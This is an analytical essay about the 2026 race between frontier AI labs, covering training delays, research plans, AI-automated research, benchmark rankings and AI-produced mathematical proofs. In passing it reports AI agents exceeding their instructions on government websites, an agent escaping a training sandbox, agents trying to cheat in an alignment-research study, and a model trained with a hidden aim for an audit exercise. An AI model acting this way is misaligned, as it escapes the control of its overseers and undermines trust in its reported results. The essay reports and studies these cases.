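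Some safety research, such as training from human feedback, has made models more useful. Caution may also help with hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has a strong motive to believe this, but few people leave the company, which is consistent with his claim.

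Carelessness can also delay a lab. OpenAI paused development of its newest models in July 2026, after a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, and again in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the second pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, links it instead to an agent's escape from a training sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing. On either account, better precautions might have prevented the pause. In the model, low safety harms a lab only if it wins and causes a disaster, whereas OpenAI was delayed while the race was still under way.

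Even a purely selfish lab would adopt precautions like human feedback and secure sandboxes. The assumption that caution slows a lab down is more plausible for other precautions, such as holding back a model that works well and would sell.

### What the delays of 2026 cost

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, Anthropic's chief executive called for labs to slow the growth in what their models can do. At the end of November he announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the delay, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. Amodei called six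 weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

The effect on research may be much smaller. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the six-week delay into the group's model of AI progress and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's researchers, and the models that help them, keep working while the large training run waits, so most of that time is not lost.

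A second measure in the essay got less notice but could matter more. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if a lab did this throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates come from the same model, so neither independently supports the other. Both also assume that the experiment becomes permanent, which Anthropic has not promised.

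Anthropic's 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of every company. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's proposals to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving near a cliff in thick fog. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 km/h would have been more accurate than 50.

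Outsiders cannot easily check whether Anthropic gave up even the six weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered if Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that faking such a public statement would be risky because an employee might expose it. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before the announcement. Parekh's *AI* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that its shares rose about 8% in early trading afterwards. One morning's share price proves little, but it gives no sign that shareholders expected Anthropic to lose its position because of the delay.

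The announcement is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic is reluctant to risk harm. It shows that Anthropic will voluntarily accept a modest delay. Moving researchers from capabilities to safety for a year, or keeping a profitable model off the market while a competitor sold a similar one, would be stronger evidence because Anthropic would be giving up more.

### Limits for everyone

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It argues that the reason to keep building AI is also a reason to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people. OpenAI wants labs to agree on limits that rise as safety methods improve, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. It suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which is calculated from pretraining loss. Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first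 limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Downes (2026) writes, in a commentary that borrows OpenAI's title, that the proposal amounts to having no limits.

OpenAI gives up nothing by making a proposal that binds nobody until others agree, so the proposal is very weak evidence of the company's appetite for risk. The September pause is better evidence, since OpenAI says it came "at a real competitive cost". But OpenAI stopped only after something had gone wrong, and while lawmakers were pressing labs to slow down. Siegler lists the reasons a cynic might give for such pauses, including a chip shortage, a wish to cut spending before a stock market listing, and an attempt to keep newcomers out. OpenAI would provide clearer evidence by accepting a limit that stopped its own best model before anyone else's.

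Warning about AI while building it is less inconsistent than it looks, though critics find it absurd. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, compares Altman's warning to a headline in *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. But in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that fears disaster still cuts corners when it expects its competitors to do so. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave the example of a lab that thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds superhuman AI and a 60% chance if anyone else does. For that lab, dropping out seems to make a good outcome less likely.

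The main question is whether taking part makes the other labs go faster. Suppose the lab in that example has a one-in-three chance of being first. By staying in, it raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. But if its presence also made everyone hurry, and this lowered the chance of a good outcome by seven percentage points whichever lab came first, the benefit would be gone. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks the example Anthropic sets is worth it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic encourages other labs to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that even its best practices are badly inadequate. Neither has measured how much faster other labs go because of Anthropic, so sincere people can disagree, and a lab's decision to keep racing reveals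 little about how dangerous its leaders think AI is.

The closer the race, the more the delays matter to a forecast. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI were equally likely to release the next major model first, and each release date followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of two months. A six-week delay at Anthropic would cut its chance of releasing first from 50% to about 31%, while a delay of two or three days would cut it to about 49%. OpenAI's pause in September would push the odds back towards Anthropic, by an amount that depends on how much of OpenAI's research continued during the pause.

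## What can be learned from a lab's research plans?

A lab's choice of method matters more than a six-week delay, and its research plans are the main public evidence of that choice. But companies also announce plans to attract investors, staff and customers, and they quietly drop some of those plans.

### Where labs reveal their plans

A lab's statement about the future is good evidence if making it falsely would seriously harm the lab. Statements in interviews rarely meet that standard. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, expected AGI around 2030 but thought 2029 was possible, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). He may well believe it, but the forecast did not commit Google to anything. Publishing a research agenda is somewhat riskier for a lab because competitors can read it, but that also gives the lab a reason to leave out its best ideas.

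A founder's statement is more credible if the founder has given something up to act on it. In August 2026 Jeff Dean left his job as Google's chief scientist to start Discovery Loop, which aims to speed up and eventually automate machine-learning research, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). This suggests Dean believes in the idea, though he could still be wrong.

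Job advertisements can reveal projects that a company has not announced. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found 21 openings at OpenAI for work on its own chips and seven in robotics, compared with nine in robotics at Google DeepMind. But one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, and Bernard, in *Tech Workers Stung by Job Listings That Aren't Real*, describes employers who were not hiring for the jobs they advertised. The skills an advertisement asks for are probably better evidence than the number of advertisements, since a company that lists the wrong skills will attract the wrong people.

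Data centres are expensive and hard to hide, but a lab can easily change what it uses them for. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems. OpenAI says that over the next week the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the difference. Announced spending totals are weaker evidence than actual data centres. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* describes the company's ambitions in October 2025. Four months later, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030. The $1.4 trillion and $600 billion figures cover different periods, but the first was clearly not a firm budget.

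Lying in an investor filing is riskier for a company than lying in a blog post, because shareholders can sue. American law protects some company forecasts that carry proper warnings, but not forecasts made in an initial public offering. Anthropic's 2026 filing therefore deserves more trust than its blog posts. However, filings mostly cover costs and contracts, and contain little about which research ideas the money will fund.

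### A test for a plan

A forecaster can ask whether a plan is specific, whether it has a date, whether the lab's spending matches it, what would count as failure, and whether the lab has met earlier targets. The table applies these questions to one plan from each of three labs.

| Question | OpenAI: automated researcher | Google DeepMind: Gemini 4 | Anthropic: detecting flaws inside models |
|---|---|---|---|
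| Specific? | Not at first | Names a model but no level of ability | Partly |
| Dated? | September 2026 and March 2028 | No date reported | 2027 |
| Matching spending? | Yes, by press accounts | Yes, a very large training run | Some; amount unknown |
| What counts as failure? | OpenAI decides | No release | No agreed test |
| Earlier targets | Abandoned a similar project | Delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro | Mixed |
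| Position in late 2026 | First target declared met | Four models released | Not yet due |

OpenAI announced its targets on a livestream in October 2025. Sam Altman said the company aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He also wrote that OpenAI might fail completely. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the later system as "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", according to Briefly's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*. A writer at The Information was struck by how specific the prediction was, although "intern" could mean many things.

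On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had met the first target, because its system could do well-defined tasks of up to a few days' work under human direction. An article from six months earlier, *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026), described a more demanding goal, a system that could run experiments on its own and make small discoveries.

The words "under human direction" matter because, in OpenAI's own data, more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. In October, agents completed 35% of such tasks without help, up from 13% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If a three-day project consisted of three such tasks with independent results, an agent working alone would finish about 4% of projects. OpenAI met its target as it later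 defined it, but not if the target requires an intern to work alone for days and usually succeed.

OpenAI's spending seems to match the plan. *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* cites a report in MIT Technology Review that the company had refocused its research on this goal. OpenAI's record on an earlier plan is less encouraging. In 2023 it gave a new team four years to work out how to align superintelligence, partly by building an automated alignment researcher, and promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team within a year, and Fortune reported that the team never received that share. OpenAI could make it easier to tell whether it has missed its 2028 target by naming in advance some projects that the system must complete.

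Google's plan was vaguer but easier to believe. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Alphabet said in July 2026 that it had started pretraining Gemini 4 and that this was its "most ambitious" pretraining run so far. A lab that has already started paying for a large training run will probably release something, and FutureSearch put the chance of a general release by the end of 2027 at about 90%. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a model on 30 September, and Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. But "most ambitious" does not specify a size or an ability, so the releases show little about whether the research went as well as Google hoped.

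Anthropic's plan concerns interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei set the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. There is no agreed list of model problems, so the goal needs a test. Anthropic researchers had already tried a possible one. They trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but could not examine its weights or training data, failed. Anthropic could repeat the exercise with many different flaws and set a pass mark beforehand.

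One of Amodei's forecasts shows why it helps to state in advance what would count as success. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn he said this was true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with, which is a much weaker claim if the forecast was about all code.

### The main technical bets

The leading labs put most of their resources into present methods, with more reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks. The best argument for this approach is how quickly it has progressed, with only about two years between o1 and the 3-SAT result. The main objection is that reinforcement learning needs something to reward. An agent may work for eight hours and get only a pass or a fail, which is very little information for so much computation, and nobody can quickly score a choice of research topic. The labs are trying to solve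 this. Denain and Hutcheson found Anthropic hiring people to build long, realistic practice environments and OpenAI hiring for work on simulators and self-play, in which a model learns by competing with itself.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think AI needs to rely much less on human examples. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that a system trained on human text will struggle to go far beyond what people already know. They propose agents that learn continuously for months or years from the measured consequences of their actions. A health assistant, for example, could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep instead of someone's opinion of its advice. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated another 100 million through reinforcement learning.

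Proofs are an unusually favourable case because a computer can check one almost immediately, while it may take years to find out whether health advice worked. Silver left DeepMind to pursue the approach at a start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, which raised about $1 billion in 2026. DeepMind is also pursuing the approach. Its *Gemini* page lists SIMA 2, an agent that learns in virtual worlds.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that text alone teaches a model too little about the physical world. He has committed to world models, which predict how a situation will change and how the system's own actions would affect it. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a network that predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel, so it could ignore details such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. The system could use these predictions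 to compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one.

The best evidence for world models comes from robotics. Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using it could pick up and place unfamiliar objects in new surroundings 65% to 80% of the time. This does not show that world models would beat language models at mathematics or programming, where language models keep improving. LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in 2026. DeepMind's Genie differs from LeCun's design because it generates interactive worlds in full visual detail.

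These research plans should change a forecast only to the extent that the forecaster thinks the research directions are promising. If AI mainly lacks an understanding of the physical world, Google DeepMind and AMI Labs look better placed than a ranking based on their language models would suggest, and Anthropic, whose job advertisements focused on its existing products, looks worse placed.

### How much AI research does AI already do?

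Automating AI research differs from a lab's other research bets because a lab that succeeds can use the result to pursue all of them. In what researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build better successors, which then help to build theirs. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces a joint statement in which leaders of the main labs say their companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Observers it describes disagree about how to read the evidence, with some seeing a path to full automation and others an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

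Google's figures from October 2026 are consistent with both views. AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). But about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research.

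The term "end-to-end" is important because speeding up only one part of research limits the time saved. Suppose writing code takes up 30% of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project still takes 73% as long as before, because choosing the question, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results take the same amount of time. Even if writing code took no time at all, the project would take 70% as long.

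Within seven weeks of announcing Argon, Google had released four Gemini 4 models. In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that AI agents control part of the compute for developing future Gemini models. These claims and the October report could both be true, although they seem to conflict. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) explains that the lab's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. If further progress was getting harder, AI's help might have kept the rate steady. The situation may also have changed in a few weeks. Kavukcuoglu gave no figure, so the October report is better evidence, although a company also has reasons to play down acceleration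 in a safety report.

OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use AI. By mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of coding-agent computation a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The tenth who used the most each used more than $7,000. Agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Emberson analyses the same spending for Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Monthly doubling cannot last, because a year of it would take the median to about $2.5 million a day. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) guesses that a jump in use in late July came from access to a new model.

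Spending shows that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't show how much they speed up research. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also grown, which may explain some of the increase. In discussing output at Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Epoch AI points out that estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI give only an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

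Agents' success also varies greatly with the task. OpenAI estimated that they succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that runs models for users. Very little of researchers' use of agents was for high-level planning. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that ability tests may not reflect real automation, so internal records like these are valuable even when publishing them benefits the company.

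In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested a larger part of the research process. They gave teams of five Claude agents a measurable fault in a small model, such as deception or giving in to a user's false belief. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, tested it with about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a separate program scored their results. The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents had never seen, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

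For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while each researcher received $150. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the top score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The researchers also excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs because agents tried to cheat. The study is strong evidence that AI can cheaply search for better methods when a good test already exists. It is much weaker evidence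 that AI can decide which test to build, or find something as unexpected as the transformer.

### When would a lead grow?

Suppose two labs each make one unit of progress a month until they have a model good enough to speed up their research, and four units a month after that. The leader reaches that point three months before its competitor. By the time the competitor reaches it, the gap has grown from three units to 12, but the competitor is still three months behind.

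Faster research can therefore widen a lead in ability without increasing the time a competitor takes to reach the leader's current level. That lag grows only if the leader has an advantage that the competitor won't get when it reaches the same point. For example, the leader might use revenue from a better model to buy scarce chips, and then advance five units of ability a month while the competitor advances four.

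Imitation can narrow the gap. If the leader in the example sells its new model after one month, the competitor can use it to speed up its own research two months early. The gap then settles at six units, or only a month and a half. Published methods also help competitors, and Chen and colleagues released their code. But access to a model may not be enough. The Rundown AI points out that competitors also need good ways of working with agents, money for repeated runs and people to supervise the agents. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its agents added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

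Bottlenecks can help competitors catch up with a leading lab even if they don't copy its work. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an argument by Epoch's head of economics, Philip Trammell, about how far researchers can divide up their work. Standard models of growth assume that doubling the number of "virtual researchers" always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell thinks the difficulty of dividing research and recombining the results could delay or prevent runaway progress. A thousand extra agents cannot use an experiment's results before it finishes. If the leader has to wait for experiments or chips, a competitor with fewer agents has time to catch up.

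A lab is most likely to extend its lead if it keeps its best model for its own researchers, has enough chips to test their ideas, and can automate the choice of experiments as well as the coding. OpenAI's and Google's data show rapid progress on coding, but people still make most of the important choices. A longer delay between a model's first internal use and its release would be a warning sign, because competitors would have to wait longer to use it in their own research.

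## Who is ahead now, and can outsiders tell?

A lab that keeps its best model for its own researchers could extend its lead without outsiders noticing, because public comparisons cover only the models that developers let others test. The rankings of those models also vary from test to test. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first on one general index and tied with OpenAI's best model on another, while OpenAI or Google led several narrower tests.

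### The order in November 2026

Artificial Analysis, the testing company that gave Meta's Muse Wonder 44 points, scored Fable 5.2 at 65. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second with about 62, inferred from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), which puts it five points above GPT-6 Astra's 57. Google came third with 61, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

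A second general measure, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, draws on many more tests. Parekh reports that the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were level on it in late November, at about 174. The research firm SemiAnalysis has a newer test, GDPx, with 206 tasks from 11 fields where the firm expects AI to matter most. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first.

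| Measure | Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Artificial Analysis) | 18 November | Claude Fable 5.2: 65; GPT-6.2 Astra: about 62; Gemini 4 Neon: 61 |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | 26 November | Anthropic and OpenAI tie at about 174 |
| Valuable professional tasks (GDPx) | 26 November | GPT-6.2 Astra first |
| Coding agents (Artificial Analysis) | 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon: 59; Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5: 58 |
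| Scientific research tasks on a computer | 17 November | OpenAI first |
| Research-level physics problems | 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second |
| Research mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | September | GPT-6 Astra: 98%, close to the maximum |

OpenAI's models look stronger at mathematics and science than at software. Kan and colleagues called GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering despite its first place. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* describes a similar profile for its predecessor, which set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics scale but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software by 164 to 167. Agents already do more of the coding than of any other part of AI research, so a forecaster who expects AI to speed up its own development might give the software scores extra weight.

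The evaluation group METR rates models on software by the length of task they complete successfully half the time, where length is how long the task would take a skilled person. When Epoch AI launched its index, a five-point rise corresponded roughly to a doubling of that length. The top score on the index rose from 166 to about 174 after GPT-6 Astra's release, which would mean tasks about three times as long if the relationship still holds.

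Leads have also become shorter. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped its index for about a year from March 2023, but the next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted little more than three months. On 27 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis index with 58. The next day, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a score of 59 for Google's model. By 11 November, Fable 5.2 was ahead of both. The lab in first place on a given day may just be the one that released a model most recently.

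### How many tests become one number

The Artificial Analysis index averages nine tests, giving a quarter of the weight each to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. One of the science tests has only 70 tasks but makes up 15% of the index. Solving five more of them would raise a model's overall score by about one point, which is the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon.

Rankings can depend more on the choice of tests than on the models. GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth of 202 models in its price range on an older version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. By 9 September Artificial Analysis (2026) had revised the tests, and GPT-6 Astra tied for first. At the end of that month Gemini 4 Argon matched its score of 53. Four weeks later Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced another version, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and Argon 50. That revision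 also widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12.

Epoch AI avoids fixed weights. It combines 41 tests by estimating a difficulty *D* for each test and an ability *C* for each model, so that the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where *a* measures how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. A model with *C* equal to *D* should get half the marks. Epoch AI fits all these numbers together from the models that different tests have in common, and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Doing well on a difficult test therefore raises a model's estimate more than doing well on an easy one.

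The formula also shows why a test separates strong models less clearly once it becomes too easy, or saturated. If *a* is 0.2, models with abilities of 166 and 174 should score about 77% and 94% on a test of difficulty 160. On a test of difficulty 140 they should score 99.4% and 99.9%, a gap so small that a few badly worded questions could reverse the order.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98% in September 2026, along with 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. These scores show that OpenAI had a very strong model at that time, but they are too close to the maximum for the tests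 to separate it from a better one.

### Practising for the test

A model can also score well because it has seen the questions, or many similar ones, in training. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to a school that teaches to the exam. It adds that most tests use tasks that are easy to grade, and that designers often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones instead of comparing them with people.

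Keeping test questions private reduces the problem. Artificial Analysis now gives 60% of its weight to tests with private questions or answers. But a developer can still train on similar tasks, and it receives the questions whenever someone tests a model on its servers. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models train for tests more aggressively. If so, those models are further behind than their scores suggest.

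Grading can introduce another bias. Artificial Analysis uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to judge the work in its test of long office projects. Using all three reduces the advantage any one of these companies might get from a judge that prefers its own style, but it doesn't help Meta or the Chinese developers, which have no model on the panel.

Hong and her colleagues tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the marking criteria on average, which is one more reason to doubt that either company had a clear general lead. A later round included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but Hong reports that none of the six models reached the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

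### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Developers can improve their position by choosing which results the public sees. The best-known case involves Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined about two million of these contests and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models before Llama 4's release. A company could test several versions and publish only the best score. If 27 equally good versions had ratings that varied by chance with a standard deviation of ten points, the top one would look about 20 points better than it was.

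Large companies also got more data from Arena. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. They also found that training a model on Arena data raised its win rate on a related test by up to 112% in relative terms.

LMArena's operators replied that any developer could ask for private testing and that they had published the policy a year earlier. They said that the study had undercounted open models and that its simulation exaggerated the benefit of testing many versions. The related test was a fixed set of questions with an AI judge, they pointed out, so the 112% gain did not apply to the live rankings. They also argued that new votes after a model's release would correct a lucky early score. (Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site.)

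New votes correct for luck, but they do not help if a company has picked the version that pleases voters most and that version is no more capable than the others. Meta reached second place with a special chat version of Llama 4, but the version it released to the public ranked 32nd when the site added it. The study is good evidence that a ranking by popular vote can mislead, but it does not show that the tests Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI use have the same faults.

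### How much each answer costs

Models usually do better when they compute for longer. On the October version of the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting, for about $1 a task, and 58 at its highest, for about $10. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 for $1.27. Anthropic therefore led for users who could pay $10 a task, but OpenAI led by about 20 points for those who could pay only a little over $1.

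Fable 5.2's lead cost even more. According to *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026), the model scored 65 points, at about 45 minutes and $26.54 a task. Gemini 4 Neon scored 61, at about 21 minutes and $6.44 a task. These figures don't show what Neon would score on four times the budget.

The best score at any price probably matters more for forecasting breakthroughs, because a lab can afford to spend heavily on a promising research problem. But the computing power each task needs also limits how many agents a lab can run on its chips. List prices are at best a rough guide to that computing power, since they include the company's chosen profit or discount.

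### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's proposal to limit AI by perplexity also offers a way to measure progress without exams. Before post-training, a model gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens that actually came next, its loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and its perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

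OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki published the company's own measurements of its models' loss on 22 November. As Parekh reads the chart, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Most of the fall since GPT-4 came in 2026. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

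Pachocki argues for using perplexity as the measure because ordinary tests go out of date, while OpenAI has tracked perplexity the same way since GPT-3.5. New abilities, such as useful coding, appeared as perplexity fell. He concedes that a given perplexity does not correspond to any one task, and that the measure does not capture the benefit a model gets from reasoning before it answers.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable, as his comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 suggested. He also objected that labs could easily game it. A lab might, for instance, add text resembling the test text to its training data. Kaplan also thought a limit on perplexity would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which the limit would not restrain.

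The bigger obstacle to ranking labs is that each measures loss on its own text, as Pachocki acknowledges. Even on the same text, their average losses may not be comparable, because labs may divide words into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100, but one lab divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their average losses per token will be 1.0 and 0.8. Labs could avoid both problems by measuring loss per character on a shared, secret text. Until they do, perplexity is useful mainly for following one lab over time.

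### What the labs have not released

OpenAI's chart included an internal model with a loss of about 0.73. Loss fell by 0.02 between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were released about ten weeks apart. At that pace, the internal model was about 15 weeks ahead of OpenAI's best released model. The estimate is fragile, because misreading the chart by 0.01 would change it by five weeks, and labs do not release models at a fixed time after training them. A low loss also does not mean that OpenAI had finished turning the model into a useful assistant.

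The line between internal and released models is also blurred. When Artificial Analysis and others first ranked Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, Google had given them only to selected users. Some of Anthropic's scores are labelled "with fallback", meaning that its safeguards can pass a request to a weaker model. Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5.1 with this setup, so the score reflects the product customers get, and the underlying model may be better.

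### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Labs have revealed more about their unreleased models by publishing results made with them. Mathematical results are especially informative because outsiders can check a proof without access to the model.

| Result | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | Published 6 October | – |
| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Published 26 October | Core found 16 October; published the same month |
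| Existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory | Published 26 October | – |
| Riemann hypothesis | – | Found 15–16 November; announced 20 November |
| VP ≠ VNP | Published 23 November | Published 23 November, before OpenAI |
| Invariant subspace problem | – | Published 2 December |

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers, and the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a weaker version. OpenAI released 377 results, including two proofs of the weaker version, and almost all of the results came from a simple prompt to a model, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Anthropic's proof of the full hypothesis came from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician on its staff, working repeatedly with Claude. Alpöge chose the general approach, and Claude then went well beyond what he had expected. He published 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check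 every step. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Lean community has verified the proof.

OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof shows that a theory of the particles carrying the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. It settles half of a famous prize problem, but the other half, the "mass gap", remains open. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, the five experts who accepted the proof complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026).

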